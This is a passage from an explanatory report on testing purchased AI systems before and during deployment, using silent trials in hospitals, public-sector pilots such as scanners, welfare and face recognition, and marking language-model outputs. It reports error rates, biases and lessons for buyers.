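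The number of alerts is easier to measure because it doesn't require knowing patients' outcomes. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial product from Annalise in shadow at seven NHS trusts in Greater Manchester (*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*). The product looks for 124 kinds of abnormality, and the buyer must choose which ones move an X-ray to the front of the queue. In two months, the trusts collected results for 13,802 X-rays that family doctors had requested, or about 230 a day.

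| Findings that trigger priority | X-rays flagged | Flagged per day | Sensitivity for known cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10.8% | 25 | 90.8% |
| 32 | 21.6% | 50 | 95.9% |
| 41 | 37.9% | 87 | 97.3% |

Clinicians chose the 32 findings after comparing the options in an Excel tool. The team estimated that, over two months, this setting would catch about 7 more cancers than the narrowest one but also flag about 1,490 more X-rays from people without lung cancer. The clinicians could weigh that extra work before any patient's place in the queue changed.

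The accuracy figures are less certain than the workload figures. The team assumed that 1% of the people in the shadow run had cancer instead of waiting to find out who did. They calculated sensitivity from 1,282 earlier patients with lung cancer whose X-ray reports had already noted an abnormality, which leaves out cancers that the human readers missed. The assumed 1% hardly affects specificity, but the PPV would fall from about 4.4% to 2.2% if the real share were 0.5%. Some of the team worked for Annalise or for Sectra, which supplied the software platform.

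### The Toronto kidney trial

Some babies have hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage of urine. It often goes away, but some children have an obstruction that needs surgery, and doctors may scan a child every few months for years to find out whether to operate. Researchers at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto built a model to predict the need for surgery from ultrasound images. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe running it on new patients from August to December 2020 without showing its predictions to the clinical team.

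| | Kidney scans | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on past cases | One fifth of 1,643 | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial, original model | 523 | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same scans, re-saved as JPEG files | 523 | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, retrained model | 711 | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first silent trial, the model flagged every kidney as obstructed, including the 387 that were not. Its sensitivity was therefore perfect, and anyone who checked only that measure would have missed the failure.

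The team first suspected that the patients were different, and they were, but the differences explained very little of the failure. The new children were younger, with an average age of 35 weeks instead of 61, and 42% of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, up from 36%. When the researchers rebuilt the model to account for age and side, the AUROC rose only to 0.51. Setting every age to zero raised it to 0.57, and doing the same for side raised it to 0.54.

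The main cause was the file format. The model was trained on JPEG images, and the new ones were PNG files. Applying the same cropping and other preparation steps to the new images had not helped, but saving the prepared images as JPEG files and reloading them raised the AUROC to 0.84, or 0.85 for the version that used age and side. JPEG compression discards some detail, and the model apparently depended on its effects.

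The model now ranked the kidneys well again, but at its threshold it still flagged about three-quarters of those without an obstruction. The team retrained it on the old and new scans together and tested it on another group of children. The AUROC was 0.92 for the version that used only images and 0.91 for the one that also used age and side. The model still flagged about half of the unobstructed kidneys, so only about one alert in five was correct. The team had aimed for high sensitivity because they considered a missed obstruction especially harmful. They did not report how the model would have performed on the second group with only the JPEG fix, so it isn't clear how much the retraining contributed.

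The subgroup results are weaker evidence than they look. In the second trial, the model caught the obstructed kidney in all six scans of girls who had one. With so few scans, the true miss rate for girls could be as high as 39%, by the calculation behind the rule of three. It could be even higher because some children had several scans and the team counted each as a separate case. The correct answer also depended on whether a child had surgery, which reflects surgeons' judgement and parents' wishes as well as the state of the kidney.

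### What could a buyer have done in Toronto?

The hospital's researchers could change anything in the model because the hospital had built it, but a buyer could have found the failure just as easily, probably on the first day. If the model had kept its sensitivity and specificity from development, it would have flagged a little under half of the live scans, and the chance of ten alerts in a row, from ten different children, would have been less than one in 1,000.

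Finding the cause would have been harder, but still possible. A buyer can ask the vendor what kind of file the model expects and compare this with what the hospital sends. Running the vendor's reference cases might have misled the buyer. If they were JPEG files, the model would have handled them correctly, and the buyer might have concluded that it didn't suit the local children. A better test is to send a reference case through the hospital's image system before the model reads it.

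Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) say in *AI as an intervention* that reviewing the differences between the populations beforehand could have saved time and resources in Toronto. That is good general advice, but in this case comparing the files would have saved more time than comparing the populations of children.

Once someone had found the cause, the buyer's IT staff or the vendor could have converted the files. The buyer might also have been able to reset the threshold. Only the vendor could have retrained the model, and a buyer that needed a specificity above 26% would have had to wait for the retrained model or reject the product.

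### A slow decline in Zurich

Most drops in performance are much less obvious than the one in Toronto. McMahon and colleagues trained their MRI model on appointments from 2015 to 2021, of which patients had missed about one in six. Its AUROC was 0.65 on appointments held back from the same years. They then ran the model silently for 13 months. Each day, it predicted which patients would miss appointments three to five working days later. Its AUROC over 5,882 appointments was 0.61.

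The mix of appointments had changed. Prostate scans rose from 2–3% of the total during the training years to 5% during the silent test. The model also relied heavily on whether the booking gave a reason for the scan. Between 2015 and 2019, 13% to 15% of bookings gave no reason, but that share later fell to 5% or 6%. The researchers had chosen their original test cases at random from the same seven years as the training cases, so that test could not show the effect of later changes.

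A buyer could not have reliably detected this decline from one month of data. The silent test covered about 450 appointments a month, of which about 75 would have been missed if the no-show rate was still one in six. With so few missed appointments, chance alone could move a month's AUROC by about 0.07 in either direction, which is more than the whole drop. Over 13 months, that margin shrinks to about 0.02. The buyer would also have had to decide whether the decline mattered, since a model with an AUROC of 0.65 was not very good at ranking patients to begin with.

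### Few trials check the outputs thoroughly

In *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) screened 891 articles and found 75 that reported silent trials and were published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUROC or PPV. Far fewer described checking the model's outputs against the clinical truth at the site, and those that did varied widely in thoroughness.

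A trial can report an AUROC without such a check because a hospital can calculate one from any label in its database, such as a billing code, even if nobody has confirmed that the patients had the disease. The Epic sepsis results showed how much the AUROC depends on the choice of label. The review's finding covers only what researchers reported, so some teams may have checked more.

The review found no formal guidelines for silent trials, and El Arab and colleagues also concluded that practice is not yet standardised. An international group called CANAIRI (Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials) is trying to standardise it. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) introduced the project in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* and argued that silent trials can also test workflow, alert thresholds, data security and fairness to local groups. According to Adelaide University's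 *Project CANAIRI*, the group plans to develop its standards by international consensus and wants trials to cover costs, law and patients' views as well. On the same page, Melissa McCradden, who leads the project, calls the silent trial the "algorithm graveyard", based on her experience at the Toronto children's hospital.

McCradden says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that she would like silent trials to become mandatory for medical AI. The evidence from Toronto supports at least a short run for any model that depends on a live data feed. A small hospital could struggle to do everything on CANAIRI's list, in which case it should first confirm that the data arrive correctly and then check a sample of outputs against what happened to the patients.

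### Late, missing and altered outcomes

Some outcomes are known soon enough to check predictions during the shadow run. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent run of a model that predicts how long children will stay at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. The hospital could compare predicted and actual stays month by month across 1,052 admissions.

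Other outcomes take much longer. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that predicts who will become homeless within 12 months, so that an agency can help them with rent. In September 2022, the researchers used it to list 100 people at risk, while the agency carried on with its existing process. By August 2023, 22 of them had used homelessness services, close to the 20% the researchers had expected. With only 100 people, the true rate could plausibly be from 14% to 31%. A buyer would have waited a year for that rough answer, and the vendor might have replaced the model in the meantime.

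Help can also prevent the event the model predicted, which makes a correct prediction look like a false alarm. In the homelessness study, 12 of the 100 people received rental assistance through the existing process. Even if the assistance had kept all 12 from becoming homeless, the model would have been right about at most 34 of the 100. A buyer that knows who received help can do the same calculation.

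That calculation is of little use in intensive care, where almost everyone receives treatment. Tonekaboni and colleagues planned to ask trainee doctors who were not responsible for the patients to assess them at the bedside and record a risk estimate before seeing the model's. The hospital can then compare the model's estimates with ones that don't depend on later treatment, although this comparison measures agreement with trainees rather than how well the model predicts what would have happened to the patient.

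Sometimes nobody learns whether the model was right. Joshi and colleagues discuss models that look for structural heart disease in an electrocardiogram, a cheap recording of the heart's electrical activity. Confirming the disease takes an ultrasound scan of the heart, which most of these patients don't get. Hiding the model's output makes the problem worse, because doctors can't order a scan in response to an alert they don't see. The hospital could offer scans to a random sample of flagged and unflagged patients, but this would cost money and affect their care, so the run would no longer be completely silent.

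Rare faults may not appear even in a long shadow run. The planned trial in Toronto's intensive care unit would include up to 1,200 patients in six months. Even with 1,200 patients, a fault that affects one patient in 1,000 would have about a 30% chance of never appearing. Adding deliberately difficult cases to the acceptance test is an easier way to look for such faults.

The cost of running a model in shadow depends largely on how much of its connection to the site's systems already exists. Kwong and colleagues say that such a trial needs enough patients, people with AI expertise, data storage and a senior clinician who can secure funding. Campanella and colleagues' software handles the common steps, but each site must build and check its own links to laboratory records and image storage. The Manchester trusts ran the product through a commercial platform and exported the results as ordinary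 data files, an approach closer to what a buyer could manage.

### What changes when staff see the output

After the silent test in Zurich, the hospital tried using the model to reduce missed appointments. A staff member telephoned high-risk patients a few days beforehand. Of the 274 patients in this group, 21.9% missed their appointment, compared with 22.0% of 460 similar patients who were not called.

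One reason is that 42% of the patients did not answer the phone. Those who did missed 18.4% of appointments, against 26.7% for those who didn't. This difference is weak evidence that the calls worked, because people who answer the phone are probably more reliable in the first place. The patients who didn't answer missed more appointments than the comparison group, even though neither group got a reminder. The study was also too small to rule out a benefit of about six percentage points.

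The predictions were weaker than the test on past cases had suggested. In that test, 31% of the 20 patients rated riskiest each week missed their appointments. The phone study also included about 20 patients a week, but only 22% of those who were not called missed theirs. A longer silent test could have measured the missed-appointment rate more precisely, but not how many people would pick up the phone.

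The way staff respond can also make a model valuable. Tonekaboni and colleagues describe a study at several hospitals in which nurses remotely monitored a deterioration model's alarms and contacted rapid-response teams about high-risk patients. Fewer patients died, but the benefit came from the alarms and the nurses together, so a hospital that bought the model without providing nurses to monitor it could not expect the same result.

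Once staff act on alerts, the model's accuracy also becomes harder to measure. Suppose 30 of every 100 flagged patients deteriorate during the shadow run. After the model goes live, staff respond to the alerts and prevent 10 of those cases. The measured PPV falls from 30% to 20%, even though the model is just as good and patients are better off. Poursoltan and colleagues warn that hospitals may mistake this effect for a decline in the model's performance, and recommend a randomised comparison where possible.

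A buyer can make that comparison by keeping the model in shadow for some staff after others start to use it. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, did this with AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model to alert clinicians during a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) explains that the tool also ran for clinicians without access to it but showed them nothing. Penda could therefore compare how clinicians with and without the alerts behaved when the tool found similar problems.

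*Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* proposes following the shadow run with alerts in a single unit or even a few beds. The hospital would decide in advance who receives each alert, how they should respond and what would make it switch the alerts off.

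## What have public-sector pilots shown?

Pilots outside medicine have usually shown how often a system raises false alarms, but few have shown how many true cases it misses. To count misses, testers need to know which of the people the system did not flag should have been flagged, and a police force or welfare office seldom learns that in its ordinary work. The pilots that counted misses used past cases with known outcomes, or volunteers whose identities the testers knew.

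### Weapons scanners in the New York subway

In July 2024 New York City began a 30-day trial of weapons scanners from Evolv, a Massachusetts company, at 20 subway stations. CBS News quotes the mayor, Eric Adams, predicting that every turnstile would eventually detect whether someone was carrying a gun. The city had not bought the scanners for the subway, and ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports that the police had signed no contract with Evolv by the month they released the results.

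The police carried out 2,749 scans, about 91 a day across all the stations. The scanners raised 118 false alarms, or 4.29% of scans. The police recovered 12 knives and no guns.

The false-alarm rate is the most useful of these figures. Allowing only for chance, the true rate would be between about 3.6% and 5.1% with this many scans. A station that scanned 10,000 passengers a day could expect around 430 false alarms. Whether that is tolerable depends on how long each check takes, how many officers each scanner needs and how many passengers refuse. ABC News noted that the four-sentence police statement covered none of these. If every knife set off an alarm, 12 of 130 alarms were correct, a PPV of 9%. ArcaMax reports that the police gave no further details of the knives, so it is unclear how many were worth finding.

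The trial could not measure the scanners' sensitivity to guns, because they found none and nobody counted any they missed. A scanner that catches every gun and one that catches none could both have produced the published figures. By the rule of three, the trial shows only that fewer than about one scan in 900 would find a gun, which could be because guns are rare or because the scanners miss them.

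A longer trial would probably have encountered some guns, but it would still have counted only the ones the scanners found. A better trial would send officers through with unloaded guns in coats, handbags and rucksacks, without telling the scanner's operators who the officers are. Fifty-nine independent passes without a miss would be enough to rule out a miss rate above 5% for guns carried in those ways, and would take a few days at most.

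Adams called the scan programme "very impressive" in late August, before the police had published any figures. By the time they did, the city's Department of Investigation was already looking into the pilot.

### A purchased risk score in Illinois

The Illinois Department of Children and Family Services bought a tool called Rapid Safety Feedback from two Florida firms, the non-profit Eckerd Connects and its commercial partner, Mindshare Technology. According to the Chicago Tribune, the $366,000 programme was central to reforms promised by a director who took office in 2015 after a series of child deaths. The Chronicle of Social Change reports that Eckerd had developed the tool in Hillsborough County, Florida. When someone reported a child to the agency's abuse hotline, the tool scored the child's risk of death or serious injury over the next two years on a scale of 1 to 100.

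Illinois's child welfare agency dropped its predictive analytics tool for at-risk children in December 2017. Gizmodo, citing the Tribune, reports that the tool had given 4,100 children a 90% chance of death or serious injury and 369 children a 100% chance. It had not flagged two children under the age of two who died after several abuse allegations. Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017) quotes the agency's new director, Beverly Walker, as saying that the tool "didn't seem to be predicting much".

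The agency could have spotted the problem with the high scores without labelling any cases. If the scores were probabilities, about 3,690 of the 4,100 children would have been expected to die or suffer serious injury within two years, a number the agency could have compared with its own totals from earlier years. But the scores may not have been probabilities. Eckerd Connects describes the tool as applying the "fact patterns" of past deaths and severe maltreatment to current cases, so a score of 90 might mean that a case closely resembles those cases, not that the child has a 90% chance of harm. A buyer needs to settle with the vendor what the scores mean before caseworkers see them.

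Eckerd stood by its model and blamed the agency's data, saying that the agency had acknowledged multiple errors in the records it supplied and that better records would have produced different results. Eckerd may be partly right, since the Associated Press (2017) reports that the agency was also changing how it indexed and linked investigations. But the tool would have had to work with the agency's records every day, so even if poor records caused the local failure, they don't excuse it.

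Live use could not show how often the tool missed a child in danger. The two deaths it missed are alarming, but calculating a miss rate requires a count of all the children who later came to serious harm. The number of false alarms is also uncertain, because caseworkers who saw the scores may have prevented some of the harm the tool predicted. A test on children reported at least two years earlier would have avoided both problems, since the agency already knew what had happened to them and no caseworker had seen their scores. It would also have exposed the errors in the records if the agency had not corrected them first.

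### Child-protection models in four English councils

What Works for Children's Social Care, a British research centre, worked with four local authorities to build models for them, so nobody bought a finished product. CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* (2021) explains that the models predicted eight outcomes at points where a social worker had to decide whether, and how far, to intervene. Each model predicted whether a case would later escalate. The researchers tested the 24 models on past cases, and none reached the average precision of 0.65 that they had set beforehand as the pass mark.

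Average precision measures how close the true cases are to the top of a ranked list. If a model ranks 100 families by risk and five of those cases later escalate, average precision is higher when those five are nearer the top.

| Position of each true case on the list | 2nd | 5th | 10th | 20th | 50th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cases so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Share of the list so far that is true | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |

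Averaging the bottom row gives an average precision of 30%, or 0.30. The same list has an AUROC of 0.85, which sounds much better. The AUROC is high because most of the 95 other families rank below most of the true cases. But a social worker who visited the top ten families would find seven whose cases never escalated.

The study's result depended on its choice of measure. Ten of the 24 models had an AUROC above 0.65, so they would have passed if the study had applied its 0.65 threshold to that more familiar measure. The outcomes occurred in only 2% to 17% of cases, and AUROC doesn't show how many false alarms result when outcomes are that rare. Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds* adds that the models missed most of the children at risk.

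The study's threshold of 0.65 for average precision was meant for recommendations that could change a family's life, and a strict threshold seems right for those. It may be too strict for lower-stakes uses when the outcome is very rare. On a long list in random order, average precision is roughly the share of true cases, so a model that scored 0.30 on an outcome that occurs in 2% of cases would do about 15 times better than chance. That might be good enough to decide who gets a friendly phone call.

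The study had limits. Its pass mark did not compare the models with social workers' own judgement, which may also miss many children. Help from social workers may have made some correct predictions look like false alarms. The failure of these models does not prove that every vendor's product would fail. Michael Sanders, the centre's executive director and a co-author, said it was now up to anyone who claimed that such tools worked to publish their results.

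In a separate article, Community Care quotes a report from Somerset council that gives a similar algorithm "a success rate of 95%". If that meant overall accuracy and the outcome occurred in 5% of cases, a program that never flagged anyone would also be right 95% of the time.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built its own model, Smart Check, to decide which welfare applications to investigate for errors or fraud. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those it investigated, and avoid bias. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

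The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators checked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the following figures for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
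| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with no problem who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Three of the rows are worse for non-Dutch applicants, but the share of wrong flags is worse for Dutch applicants. No adjustment can equalise all four rows when the groups really differ in how often their applications have problems. The city chose to equalise the third row because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly.

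It did this by changing how much weight each past case had in training. Among applicants whose cases had merited investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse for applicants without problems. On past applications, the gap between nationalities disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

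In mid-2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications, and the bias came back in the opposite direction.

| More likely to be wrongly flagged | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, past applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, past applications | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live applications | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

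The model also led to more investigations than before, and the share that found a problem hardly changed. Part of the reason is that more than half of the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was too low for live use and that the city could easily have raised it, but had no equally simple explanation for the reversed bias.

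Some of the reversal could be chance. Suppose that 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, a rate 22% higher. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in 13. That uncertainty is a reason for more testing, and Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted roughly another year of it. But the model had already failed to reduce investigations, and every extra month of testing would have put more real applicants under investigation.

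The pilot could not fully compare the model with caseworkers either. The Pulitzer Center says that a person reviewed the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports says that the model had replaced the old process, leaving nothing to compare it with. Both accounts could be true, since the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register describes an employee checking the applications that the model had flagged. Such a check finds wrong flags, but it does not show which applications a caseworker would have picked without the model. Caseworkers would have had to screen the same applications without seeing the model's answers to show that.

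Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city estimated its spending at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. It then went back to using caseworkers, who were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis. The city knew this only because it had measured the existing process as well as the model, which few public bodies do.

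Lighthouse Reports had to rely on the city to run its tests because privacy law barred access to individual records. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier figures, but the differences did not change the conclusions.

### Face recognition and an expert public tester

British police forces buy face-recognition software from commercial vendors, and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the country's public measurement institute, has run several of the tests on it. The software compares a face with a stored list of faces and reports a match if the similarity score is above a threshold.

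In the first test, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) examined the NEC software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were already using. The laboratory recruited 405 people, mostly through agencies that supply film extras, along with some police cadets. In the summer of 2022 they walked repeatedly past police cameras in London and Cardiff among the ordinary crowd. Each wore a barcode that staff scanned after every walk, so the testers knew who had passed and when. New York's trial had no such known cases. The testers later replayed the video against about 178,000 custody photographs, once with the volunteers' pictures added to measure sensitivity and once without them to measure false alerts.

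At a threshold of 0.60, the software recognised the volunteers on 89% of their walks. The false-alert rate depended on the length of the watchlist, because each extra face is another chance of an accidental match. As long as the rate is small:

false-alert rate with a list *c* times as long ≈ *c* × original false-alert rate

Mansfield observed a false-alert rate of 0.30% with the full list, which implies false alerts for about 1 in 6,000 people with a list of 10,000 faces and 1 in 60,000 with a list of 1,000. On the busiest day, about 38,000 people walked towards the cameras, so the longer of these two lists would have produced about six false alerts and the shorter one probably one or none. If ten people on the longer list had walked past, about nine would have set off an alert, and about 60% of all alerts would have been correct. If only one person on that list had walked past, about 12%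 of alerts would have been correct.

The 89% is probably a little high, because Mansfield first got 85% at that threshold, then relaxed the settings that decide which faces the software processes and retested on the same videos. The test also exposed a fault that no vendor's figures would have predicted. Extreme heat in Cardiff made the cameras fail, and the replacement recognised fewer people until the testers adjusted the software to accept smaller faces and faces turned further from the camera.

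The latest of these tests is the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (March 2026). It used the same videos to test a different vendor's product.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False alerts, 18,000 faces | False alerts, 1,800 faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 19,000 |
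| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 | Under 1 in 100,000 |

The software's fairness also depended on the threshold and the length of the list. National police guidance suggests that false alerts should affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 people. At a threshold of 50, the rate for Black women would be about 1 in 370 with the longer list and 1 in 3,700 with the shorter one. The laboratory therefore judged the software unfair with the longer list and fair with the shorter one. At a threshold of 40, it judged the software unfair with both.

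A verdict of "fair" sometimes meant only that there was too little evidence of unfairness. A threshold of 55 produced only seven false alerts, involving three people in total, and the laboratory counted the software as fair because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. In the NEC test, sensitivity was 83% for Black women and 90% for everyone else. A gap that large would arise by chance 5.1% of the time, just above the 5% limit, so that result also passed. A police force would do better to record such results as "not enough evidence".

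Reusing the videos lets a buyer compare products on the same faces and costs far less than filming again. But all five days were bright and sunny, and the volunteers were told not to look down at their phones as they approached the cameras. None of the tests covered the officers who decide whether to act on an alert.

### The Police National Database

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) had more direct consequences. It tested Cognitec software that the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, had bought to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. Officers use the software after a crime to identify people in pictures. The laboratory searched about 180,000 photographs for volunteers' faces.

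| Threshold | Sensitivity | False matches, White people | False matches, Asian people | False matches, Black people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |

The last three columns show how often a search for someone who was not in the collection still returned a face above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.80, this happened in 9.9% of searches for Black women and 0.4% of searches for Black men. Reporting only an overall false-match rate of 2.7% would have hidden both this gap and the racial gap.

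Police searches are harder than the laboratory test. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), officers search a database of about 19 million photographs, roughly 100 times as many as the laboratory used. If each extra photograph added an independent chance of error, more than nine in ten searches for someone not in the database would return at least one wrong face at a threshold of 0.80. The true share is probably lower, because the same few faces tend to cause many of the false matches. The test pictures were also mostly clear and well posed, but police often have only security-camera footage. The 99% sensitivity is unlikely to hold for such footage.

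The Home Office responded by buying a new algorithm, which it says the police can use at settings with no significant differences between groups. It planned to test the new algorithm in early 2026 and asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces had used the old one. It also pointed out that trained officers check every match before anyone acts on it, but the laboratory did not test how well this safeguard works.

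The Home Office added face recognition to the database in 2013 and upgraded it in 2021, but it did not commission this test until the winter of 2023, when police were preparing to search far more often. By the time the results came out in December 2025, forces were running about 25,000 searches a month.

### Why some pilots led to a decision

| Pilot | Bought or built | Right answers known for unflagged cases? | What happened |
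|---|---|---|---|
| New York scanners | Vendor's product on trial | No | No contract when the results came out |
| Illinois risk score | Bought | Only for a few cases | Dropped after live use |
| English councils | Built for the authorities | Yes | No model passed |
| Amsterdam Smart Check | Built by the city | Partly | Stopped after the live pilot |
| Police National Database | Bought | Yes | Home Office bought a replacement |

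Five cases are too few to prove what makes a pilot work, but the New York trial differs from the others in that the police published no criteria for failure, such as a maximum number of false alarms or a minimum share of guns detected. Supporters could therefore point to the knives and critics to the false alarms, with no agreed standard for judging the trial. The English study had a numerical threshold for its models. Amsterdam published no threshold, but it had stated the model's purpose, and a rise in investigations clearly went against it.

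It also helped to have someone with the authority and willingness to end the project. Groot Wassink said it would have been very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm, and Walker ended a programme that her predecessor had championed. The English researchers had no authority over councils that were already using similar tools.

Illinois made a clear decision, and probably the right one, but on weak evidence. It could not tell whether the model, the move from Florida or its own records had caused the trouble, so it learned little that would help it judge the next product. The laboratory's tests were more useful because they gave the police a table of settings with the errors to expect from each. However, the tests required hundreds of volunteers and access to custody photographs, which a single council could not easily arrange.

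### Failures that nobody reports

These pilots are not a representative sample, because each became public through an unusual effort. Amsterdam handed over its code and results after a records request, but Lighthouse Reports spent more than a year fighting to get similar material elsewhere. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never tested its own fraud model for bias. A newspaper revealed the Illinois scores.

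Even regulators may not hear of a problem. DIGIT reports that Britain's data-protection regulator was disappointed that nobody had told it about the bias in the police database. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but attributed this to luck rather than design.

Sanders, in *We need to talk about machine learning*, estimated that around ten English authorities were using machine learning to identify high-risk cases involving children. If some of them quietly abandoned a product, a council considering it would probably never know, because neither vendors nor officials have much reason to publicise a failed purchase.

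A public register can omit a pilot's results. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, correctly marks the model as out of use. But it lists the advantages the city expected before the pilot, including that the model is better than staff at identifying which applications merit investigation, and leaves out the live results that contradicted this. An official in another city who relied on the entry could easily conclude that the model had worked.

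## Do these tests work for purchased language-model tools?

An acceptance test still works for a tool that writes text, but people usually have to mark the outputs against a written guide because few of the tool's tasks have a single correct answer. These tools are built on language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Buyers use them to write up medical appointments, summarise files and answer questions from the public.

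Two good summaries of the same file may share almost no sentences, so a program can't simply compare the output with a reference label. The tool may answer the same question differently each time, because most language models choose partly at random among likely words. In a conversation, each answer affects what the user asks next. The model often runs on the vendor's servers, where the vendor can replace it without telling the buyer.

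Published studies are a poor substitute for a local test. Bielick and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare. Only 5% of those studies used real patient data, and 0.2% tested administrative work.

### Marking text

In early 2024 Australia's securities regulator, ASIC, ran a comparison that a buyer could copy. Amazon Web Services carried out the trial for it, using Meta's Llama2-70B to summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry and note any mention of ASIC. Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024) reports that five ASIC employees marked summaries by staff and by the model without knowing that a model had written any of them. The staff summaries got 61 of 75 marks and the model's got 35.

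Those scores come from a model that is long out of date, and the team spent only a week adjusting it and its instructions. Accounts of the trial's size also differ. Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance* mentions five submissions, while an official quoted in IDM's *ASIC calls a halt to GenAI test* recalls about 50 summaries.

The design is still useful. Marking the staff's work gave ASIC a realistic standard, since the staff lost almost a fifth of the marks. Three of the five markers later said they had suspected the trial involved AI, so a buyer should put all the outputs in the same layout to make their origin harder to guess.

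A buyer should also include some tasks where the right answer is that there is nothing to report. According to a comment quoted in interest.co.nz's *The Australian Securities and Investment Commission assessed if GenAI is good*, when a submission didn't mention ASIC, the staff summary said so, but the model's summary included analysis that wasn't in the document.

Overall impressions can be unreliable. ASIC's chair told senators that the model's summary was bland but not misleading, while Amazon's draft report said some summaries contained misleading information. A marking guide that lists specific errors makes such disagreements easier to settle.

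The guide can be short. University of California, Davis Health made one for an AI scribe, software that listens to an appointment and drafts the doctor's note. Over two months in 2024, 31 doctors used the scribe and graded 356 of its 7,545 drafts (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). For each graded draft, they answered four questions and rated any error from 0, for negligible risk, to 5, for serious and imminent risk if nobody corrected it. The form typically took 38 seconds to fill in.

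| Error | What the doctor looked for | Drafts with the error | Drafts with the error rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Something the doctor would have recorded | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Invention | Something nobody said | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Wrong inclusion | Real remarks included by mistake or attributed to the wrong person | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Bias | Wording or gaps that could lead to unfair treatment | 1.1% | 0.6% |

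Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained an error rated 4 or 5, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes. Allowing only for chance, the true share could be about 3% to 8%. At 5.3%, the scribe would have produced about 400 such drafts in two months, before any corrections.

An average score would have hidden these errors. Taylor and colleagues gave each draft a quality score out of 4, and the median was 4.0. Only 11 drafts scored below 3, so at least 8 of the 19 dangerous drafts scored 3 or more. A buyer should count serious errors separately and set a limit for them.

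Total scores can mislead in comparisons too. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, markers compared 18 pairs of notes. The scribe's notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' 34.6, largely because the scribe's were better organised and more thorough. On accuracy alone, the clinicians' notes scored slightly higher, at 4.83 out of 5 against 4.67. That gap amounts to about three marks across 18 notes, too few to show which notes were more accurate.

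The doctors in California marked drafts of their own appointments, so they knew what the patient had said. But they were volunteers, most marked fewer than the 20 drafts requested, and nobody checked their marks. An acceptance test works better if two people mark each output independently, using a recording or the source documents. They can start with 50 outputs, measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, and rewrite the marking guide where they disagree. They then use the final guide to mark every output, including the first 50.

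### Finding realistic tasks

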